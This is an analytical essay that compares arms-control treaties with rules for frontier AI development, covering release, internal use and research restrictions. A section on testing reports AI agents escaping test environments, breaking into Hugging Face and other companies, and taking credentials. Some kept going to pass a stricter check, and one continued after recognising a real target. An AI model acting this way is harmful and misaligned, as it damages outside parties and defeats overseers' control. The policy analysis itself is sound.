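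It is harder to show that the treaties themselves helped. In the four subjects that give individual soldiers the least discretion (gas and germs, bombing, truces and conduct at sea), neither side committed a violation in 57 per cent of pairs where both had ratified the relevant treaty, compared with 37 per cent where neither had. The gap comes from bombing, which has a poor record. No treaty on bombing ever took effect, so all 80 bombing pairs fall into the group without ratification. Subtracting them from Morrow's tables leaves 39 pairs in that group, of which 24, or 62 per cent, had no violations, so treaties no longer show an advantage.

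In Morrow's fuller models, which account for the subject and other factors, ratification by both sides still strengthens reciprocity and somewhat improves compliance. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) adds that democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, while ratification does not change how other states behave. These effects are smaller than the differences in compliance between subjects.

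Reciprocity best explains the Geneva Protocol's record, but it explains the record on landmines less well. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, describes two situations in which retaliation cannot protect a rule. A state may gain from ignoring the rule even if its enemy ignores it too, or the rule may hurt the enemy so much that nobody can expect the enemy to keep it. Finland is in the first situation, because a country defending a long border benefits from mines even if the invader also has them.

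Morrow's data also stop in 1991, before states adopted four of the eight agreements compared here, and they cover use in war but not possession. Chilton notes in *Gaming the Laws of War* that wars within countries are now more common than wars between them. Whatever kept Hitler from using tabun on British troops did not stop Syria from gassing its own citizens.

### What monitoring costs

A state can prove that it is complying by letting others inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to this, even though arms control would save both sides money. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. The secret effort succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and monitoring exposes an unfinished effort with probability τ. A finished weapon becomes known anyway, so the cheating is discovered with probability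 λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5, that is 0.55. The monitored state will comply only if the probability of discovery, multiplied by its loss if the deal collapsed, is at least its expected gain from arming minus the cost of the effort.

That condition sets a minimum for monitoring. There is also a maximum, because an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Past some point, the monitoring state would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. Agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. This problem doesn't arise if spies or satellites already provide enough information.

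Coe and Vaynman test this against three historical cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. British ministers feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". After 1991 Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security office, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because the visits could have helped the United States overthrow him. In the 1980s the superpowers failed to agree on "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles. They reached agreement when the United States proposed inspecting a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

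These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem arose in some very expensive rivalries. That doesn't mean the problem explains 40 per cent of failures, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves.

Their theory covers whether states sign an agreement, not whether they keep it, so it can explain only part of the table. It fits the ABM Treaty, which the superpowers verified by satellite, and the American refusal in 2001 to let inspectors near biodefence work. It fits the biological convention less well, because it implies that the United States should not have signed a deal that offered so little chance of catching a cheat. The United States signed anyway, having already given up its own biological weapons, so it lost little by doing so.

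A use-only ban avoids much of this problem because people can learn, without inspecting a factory, that gas shells have hit a town, although they may need to examine samples to prove it.

### Telling military from civilian work

According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to monitor. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. This depends on their size and appearance, whether they follow the same path of development, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one converts into the other. The second is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes many unrelated secrets.

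Vaynman and Volpe apply this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have reached several agreements on them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is fairly isolated, so states can tolerate intrusive inspections. Military ships and aircraft are easier to distinguish from civilian ones but are widely used, and their treaties rely on national intelligence or restricted visits. Almost no agreements exist in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is in use everywhere, as with drones and cyber weapons.

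The scheme fits the two rows of the chemical convention, since the purpose of a tonne of sarin is obvious and that of a tonne of chlorine is not. It explains less about biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological agents in similar terms, as specialised weapons with civilian counterparts throughout the economy, yet only the chemical convention has inspectors. Biological agents may be just enough harder to recognise to account for this, but politics could explain it equally well. Military lasers also come close to the dead zone, because so many lawful devices resemble the banned one. The laser ban exists partly because it requires no verification.

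### A count of 128 agreements

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) came out of a two-day Uppsala University event in April 2026, where about 60 people, from graduate students to arms control professionals, worked with the university's arms control data. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation and none. Nearly 40 per cent had none. Seventeen new agreements in the 1990s had independent verification, but no new ones in the 2000s did.

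Two days is enough to find large contrasts in an existing database, and those two are probably real, but settling borderline cases takes longer. Wan and colleagues list the SALT agreements among those with independent inspection, but Lamberth and Scharre say that the superpowers monitored compliance through their own intelligence gathering, which none of the four levels covers. The zero for the 2000s may also be too low, because in 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from their territory and requires international safeguards.

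The count of treaties by decade also doesn't measure compliance. Two of the eight agreements compared here, the Geneva Protocol and the laser protocol, have no oversight, yet their compliance records are very different. Wan and colleagues suggest that verification needs mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability. That is plausible for the end of the Cold War, but the count can't test it.

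### Does the stage have an effect of its own?

Three of the table's four bans on use or deployment held, compared with two of the five that also cover development. A state can break a wider ban in more ways, so these counts don't show that narrow bans work better. If only the Geneva Protocol's ban on use had applied, most of what the Soviet Union did at Biopreparat would have been lawful. The record of compliance would look better, but the world would have been no safer.

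It is fairer to compare the same act under both kinds of ban. After possessing gas became illegal, about as many governments used it as before, but on a much smaller scale. Armies rarely used germ weapons under either kind of ban, so germ weapons offer no contrast. The strongest evidence is still the difference between sarin and chlorine under one treaty, which suggests a moderate effect on use.

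The effect on timing is much clearer, judging by Finland's empty depots and the absence of American interceptors in space. A ban that also covers possession gives other states time to react, but only if the parties comply. Because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, it gave the world no warning of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

### States ban what they can spare

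All of these comparisons suffer from selection bias. Governments propose bans on weapons they can spare, negotiators drop the clauses that would require real sacrifice, and states that want the weapon stay out. High compliance may therefore show only that the treaty required little. In "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?", a 2005 article cited in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, the political scientist Jana von Stein asked whether treaties change how states behave or mainly attract states that would have complied anyway.

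The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical, and it accuses Washington of overlooking violations to protect the negotiating process. Biopreparat supports the sceptics' case, but the radar at Krasnoyarsk does not, because the United States kept pursuing the matter. The superpowers also destroyed a whole class of working missiles under the treaty that Coe and Vaynman describe, so rivals do sometimes give up weapons that matter to them.

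Selection is least convincing as an explanation when a government gave up something it wanted and could have kept. The United States did this with blinding lasers and with the missile defence tests that Congress refused to fund, Finland with mines, and South Korea with chemical weapons. Each case may have another explanation, but together they make it hard to believe that treaties only record what states would have done anyway.

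The table also has only nine rows, five of which count as held. Even if outcomes were unrelated to military value, the two weapons of lowest value would both land among those five by chance 10 times in 36, or more than a quarter of the time. The rows aren't independent either, since three concern chemical weapons. No statistical method can separate half a dozen explanations with so little data, so the details of particular decisions carry more weight here than the pattern in the table.

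### Verdicts written too early

In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre counted the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as successes. That was a reasonable view before the withdrawals began.

The five states that left the mine ban are about 3 per cent of all that have ever belonged to it, but they are also five of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia. Only Norway, the sixth, has stayed. The ban has mostly failed to keep the parties with the strongest reason to want mines, although all five left lawfully. Decades of compliance by states that feared no invasion were a poor guide to whether these states would stay.

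The same caution applies to the bans that still look successful, especially the laser protocol, which has not yet come under the kind of pressure Finland faced.

### What a use-only ban seems to need

A ban that covers only use has to hold when a commander has the weapon in stock and wants to use it. The marks show how strong the evidence is that each condition matters, not how easy the condition is to meet.

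1. Armies can do without the weapon against the enemies they actually face. Strong. Gas stayed in the depots when both sides had masks and came out when one side had none.
2. The user expects to suffer for it soon, through retaliation in kind or some other penalty. Strong. Morrow's data and the history of gas agree on this, and Italy and Iraq show what happens when nobody imposes a penalty.
3. Only senior commanders can order the use. Moderate. The pattern across Morrow's subjects is clear, but there are few subjects and they differ in other ways.
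4. Others can detect the use and identify the user. Moderate. Retaliation needs a target, though laboratories have confirmed tear gas in Ukraine without stopping it.
5. The rule allows few exceptions. Moderate. Bombing, submarines and tear gas all support this, while the laser protocol has so far survived a vague line.
6. Both sides in a war have accepted the rule. Weak. Morrow finds some effect, but Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol, and so were Iraq and Iran.
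7. Governments agree on the ban before armies depend on the weapon. Weak. Blinding lasers fit, but the 1899 declaration on gas shells does not.
8. Inspectors watch the stocks, or the weapon takes long to prepare. Weak. Neither was true of gas in Europe between 1939 and 1945, when the ban on using it in battle held. Both matter far more to a possession ban.

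## For a frontier AI model, where does research end and deployment begin?

A state that wants nerve gas weapons has to move from laboratory research to factory production, and other countries may notice the factory. A company that builds frontier AI models doesn't need a separate factory, because the data centres that train a model can also run it, and nearly everything they do is lawful. A model still goes through stages that resemble a weapon's, but several of them overlap, and a model can do harm before its developer has finished making it.

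### From algorithm to published weights

| Stage | Nearest weapon stage | Who can run the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm research | research | nobody yet, apart from small trial models | nothing to withdraw |
| Training | development and production | the training team | yes |
| Testing | firing prototypes on a range | staff and outside testers | yes |
| Internal use | deployment, and often use | employees | yes |
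| Limited release | transfer to a trusted ally | chosen customers | yes, if the weights stay with the developer |
| Public service | deployment and use | anyone with an account | yes |
| Published weights | transfer to everybody | anyone with a copy and enough chips | no |

Algorithm research is the closest match to a weapons laboratory. A researcher finds a way to get more capability from the same chips, tests it on small models and writes it up, and after that nobody can destroy the knowledge. Putting it to use is much faster, though. Germany needed at least five years to get from the first sample of the nerve agent tabun to a working factory, while an AI company can use a better training method in its next training run, on machines it already owns.

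Training both develops a model and produces it. A run ends with one set of model weights, which the company can copy for almost nothing, so it never needs to train a second set. Unlike a half-made artillery shell, a model in training may already be acting, because developers teach it partly by setting it tasks on computers and rewarding success. In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got onto the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

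Satellites can see prototype shells being fired on a test range, but they can't distinguish a model test from other computing in a data centre. To learn the worst a model could do, testers often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have, so a model under test may be more dangerous than the same model on sale.

Internal use starts when employees give the model real work. This resembles deployment, except that a model at work is already in use, whereas a shell issued to a gun crew has not yet been fired. Unlike a shell, the model can also help design its successor.

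In a limited release, the developer gives a few chosen customers access to a model. The customers usually receive only the model's answers while the model stays on the developer's machines, whereas an ally that receives shells can keep them for good. The developer can still lose control over who uses the model. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached its restricted Mythos model through a contractor's systems, days after the limited release.

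A public service extends the same arrangement to millions of people, most of whom want help with ordinary work. Chlorine is a better comparison here than sarin, because its harmful uses are a small part of a large lawful trade. Publishing the weights goes further, because recipients can remove the safeguards and pass copies on. The nearest equivalent would be selling a weapon to every country, though each buyer would have only as many as it had bought.

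### Closer to a stockpile than to a blueprint

Anyone with a trained model's weights and enough chips can run it, whereas someone with a weapon blueprint still has to find materials and build a plant. Moving the model from testing to real work mostly means changing its instructions and permissions, which can take only hours. By comparison, reconstitution took about two years for American missile interceptors, and Finland expects its landmines to take about as long.

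Copying a model's weights is also quick. For example, a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary fast office connection of one gigabit per second. Unlike stealing shells, copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

A rule that banned deployment but let companies train and keep their models would therefore leave them much like the parties to the Geneva Protocol, who could keep their weapons but promised not to use them. Restricting access to a stored model does little to change this, because the company can restore access. OpenAI (2026) says that after the incident described below, it deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and removed researchers' access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but a company that has encrypted a model can decrypt it. Deleting every copy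 would create a real delay, because the company would have to repeat the training.

The comparison with a stockpile has limits, because a shell can be fired only once, while a model can do any number of tasks. How many it can do at once depends on how many chips are running it, which gives the other side something physical to monitor. A model copied to a place without enough chips can't be used there for large-scale work.

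A stockpile of sarin has no peaceful purpose, so a government can destroy it without losing anything else. A model that can break into computers is usually the same one that writes and repairs software, and it is hard to remove one skill and keep the other. A company asked to delete its best model would therefore have to give up its main product too.

### Internal use is deployment inside the laboratory

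*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes internal deployment as a developer making its own model available within the company, for anything from routine office work to whole projects handed over to the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and some models never leave the company. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also cites a common view among researchers that the most capable models are often the internal ones. A rule that applies only at release would not cover those models while they are furthest ahead of anything the public has seen.

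The amount of work involved has grown quickly. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its headline figure from a securities filing in which Anthropic also said that its engineers increasingly direct and review the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

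Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its models also wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

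These reports measure different things. Anthropic counted who led the work, using ratings from its own models, which may be generous. Google measured how fast results improved. A model could lead a quarter of a company's research without making the company much faster, if progress depends mainly on computing power or on how quickly people can check the results. Evidence for a large speed-up is still mixed, but evidence for deployment is much better, since both companies use their models for real tasks every day.

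If a treaty banned release but permitted research, and the parties treated internal use as research, a company could keep its best model in-house and use it to build a better one. Work permitted under the ABM Treaty probably shortened the wait for an interceptor by about eight years. With the AI treaty, there would be hardly any wait because the company would already have a working model, and the capability would keep growing while the ban was in force.

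Banning all internal use would stop researchers from studying a model's faults, because they cannot do that without running it. Experiments on a model are also hard to separate from work done by it. An engineer who asks a model to find a bug in the training code for its successor is getting real work out of it, and is also doing research in any ordinary sense of the word.

### Break-ins during testing

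Testing a model can hurt outsiders. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and the models were searching for the answers to the test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found that they had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

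An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, so even a perfectly enforced ban on release would not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but they kept going because they expected a stricter check.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found break-ins at three more organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's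 live data, and it carried on despite recognising that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used credentials stolen from a security firm to get further into that firm's network. An internal model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. According to Axios, Meta has also reported break-ins by one of its models during testing.

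Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the open internet connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's decision to continue less well. OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to a configuration mistake, because its models worked to get out. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". It paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

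The break-ins did little damage compared with a laboratory accident such as the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, and nobody is reported to have died. But they raise the same problem for a rule based on purpose, because they happened during tests that both companies were running to learn what safeguards their models needed. A general-purpose criterion would surely count that as a protective purpose.

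OpenAI could have avoided much of the harm and still run the tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Testers have to remove some safeguards to measure how well a model can hack, because the model must be able to try, but they can keep the monitoring on and the connection closed.

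### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the first major law to address whether such tests count as research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended that July. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer makes and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

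Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the exemption puts the summer's tests beyond the Act's reach. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, has said something similar about research in general. Its *Scope and objectives* states that research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation".

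The exception for real-world testing seems meant for deliberate trials, because the Act defines a "real-world testing plan" with objectives and a set duration. The models did reach the real world, but neither company planned to test them on Hugging Face or a stranger's database.

The opposing argument starts from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the duty to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks covered. If Article 2(8) excluded everything that happens before a sale, the word "development" in Article 55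 would have little effect.

The companies have also made their own promises. Pistillo notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to assess these risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. The code is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories.

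There seems to be a good case for applying Article 55 to models that were already on the market. OpenAI describes only its prototype as "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market when it took part. Article 55 is harder to apply to the prototype, which did most of the damage, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to sell this one.

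Internal use might bring such a model back under the Act. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and Pistillo argues that this covers a company's own staff. The Act's preamble also treats a general-purpose model as on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, so the model could be covered even if the Act regulates such models only once they are on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

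An American company could still argue that its European staff never used the model, so it did not put the model into service in the Union. Pistillo considers the meaning of "put into service" unsettled.

A company might instead claim that a model that only does AI research falls under the scientific exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo doubts this, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. As a guide to where the boundary might lie, he uses the EU's chemicals law, which counts work as scientific only if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Studying a small model deliberately trained to misbehave would pass a similar test, while using a frontier model to improve the next product would not. Pistillo admits that scale is an awkward measure, since particle physicists do pure science with enormous machines.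 Purpose is little better, because a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next commercial model.

The Commission has not yet taken a formal position on this. Its power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins, though the duties had already applied for a year. The companies had volunteered documents that the Commission's AI Office judged insufficient. Constantin reports that the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said on 6 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal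 research, which would be the Article 55 argument. The fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

### What a developer can still take back

A model that stays on its developer's machines is much easier to monitor and control than a landmine, because the developer can record what it does, limit who uses it and for what, and turn it off. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, including break-ins that the victims had missed. Nobody could reconstruct the history of a minefield that way. Such records would also help chemical weapons inspectors, who were still trying to account for Syria's programme more than a decade after the country joined the convention.

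A served model can also be withdrawn very quickly, and restored about as quickly if the developer keeps the weights. International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Anthropic pulled two models on 12 June 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access by foreign nationals. By contrast, the United States took 26 years to destroy its stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Anthropic still had the weights, and both models were back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

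Records help only if someone reads and understands them. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance. Hugging Face found and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

This control depends on the developer keeping the weights private. Once the developer publishes them or a thief copies them, other people can run the model on machines the developer cannot monitor. Open models also help defenders, and Hugging Face used some to investigate the attack on its systems. But OpenAI expects open models to have abilities comparable to those of its test models soon, and people could then still get those abilities elsewhere if one company withdrew a model from its servers.

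## Which AI rules and proposals restrict release, and which restrict research?

In 2026 the American government used its powers over frontier AI to control who could get a model, but left companies free to train new ones. Politicians and researchers proposed rules that would apply earlier in development, but none was in force by early December. OpenAI voluntarily paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

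| Measure | Stage it acts on | Force | How long the restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | release | company's choice | about two months, until a similar model went on general sale |
| US export-control order, 12 June 2026 | release | binding | 19 days |
| US government access before release, June 2026 | release | voluntary | up to 30 days' early access, which need not delay a release |
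| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | release | bill | not in force |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | development, internal use and release | discussion draft | not in force |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | development | company's choice | largest run still on hold in late August |
| Reported request on cryptography, December 2026 | research | request | the companies announced no pause |
| Draft superintelligence agreement, November 2025 | research and training | researchers' proposal | not in force |
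| Autonomous weapons talks | mainly use | no treaty | not in force |

### Limits on release

In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less clear gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

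Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, which was short for the work involved. In Anthropic's public ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). The safeguards on Fable 5 may have lengthened the head start if they kept most customers from using its full hacking ability.

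The Commerce Department's export-control order came three days after Fable 5 went on sale and kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. Such an order does little to hold back a capability that one company has already built and others are pursuing.

An executive order that June also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that officials would not disclose how the framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). So outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or how often it asks a company to wait.

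Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify the model's safety, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Requiring approval for release does not by itself control how a company uses a model internally. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, who could also observe internal use.

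Several other American proposals rely on emergency powers. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A September draft of a Senate bill would have let the government block models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

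The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, is mostly about disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version, lists transparency reports, independent audits, incident reports and an emergency authority. The bill's lowest tier covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. State laws already enacted take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that those of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws do not directly restrict release or research, though a company that must publish its safety plan may be more reluctant to ignore it.

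Companies also have an interest in how these powers turn out. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### The SAFE AI Act and the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act would intervene earlier than the other American bills. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, all members of the House, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the bill. The bill provides for civil penalties.

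Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), campaign groups had asked Senate leaders for examination at both points. Such testing would cover internal use, which a release rule does not, at least for models that a company declares.

The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could limit the inputs to development and set a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

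None of the eight weapons agreements limits a rate of improvement. The ABM Treaty set a fixed limit on launchers, which did not change as rocket engineering improved. A limit on the growth rate would still let capability accumulate. If a regulator allowed some measure of capability to double every year, it could be 32 times higher after five years. Officials would also need a measure that companies could not easily manipulate, and a company may not know how capable a model is until after training it.

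A more immediate weakness is the delay before most of the bill applies. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill immediately. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, so the rules would probably first apply to models quite unlike those their drafters had seen.

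A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track the extent to which AI systems research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, which over 1,300 people at the main AI companies, including chief executives, signed in July. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Tracking would not itself restrict this development, but officials could hardly enforce a limit on its pace without it.

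### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. If the report is right, a government asked companies to pause a line of research, which is rare in the history of arms control.

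The two companies answered in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and said that the public faced no immediate threat. They announced no pause, but Ma (2026) reports that they restricted access to the work, and Constantin (2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

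So the companies limited the spread of knowledge but kept the right to produce more. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, codes built on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027. The knowledge must therefore stay secret for several months to protect even them, and longer to protect slower organisations. Both companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could too.

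The companies defend the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also opposed slowing research, arguing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

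A case from the summer supports them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that in effect halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it.

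That argument is much stronger for new codes than for old ones. Once the government has told everyone to replace a code, a more efficient way to break it helps attackers more than defenders. A narrow pause on research into breaking old codes might make sense, but a pause on all cryptography research would also stop people from testing the replacements.

### A draft agreement that restricts research

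The most detailed proposal to restrict AI research itself comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China.

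The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing. People could keep using existing models.

Article VIII then restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

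- better training methods for general-purpose models, if they would greatly raise capability or cut the computing needed
- ways to train models across scattered sites, or to evade the limits on computing
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled (monitored by governments). Parties could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain lawful if it did not advance general abilities.

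This goes well beyond the biological weapons draft that Britain proposed in 1969, which would have banned only research "aimed at production". Article VIII applies according to what the research would achieve, whatever its purpose. Officials would have to predict results, as American officials now do for dangerous germ research, but would not have to prove intent. The suspended tuberculosis projects show that such predictions can lead officials to restrict ordinary work.

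Scher and colleagues offer several precedents from national law and scientific practice, including the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. Secrecy did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies. The difficulty of making bomb fuel has probably done more than secret designs to keep other countries from building one.

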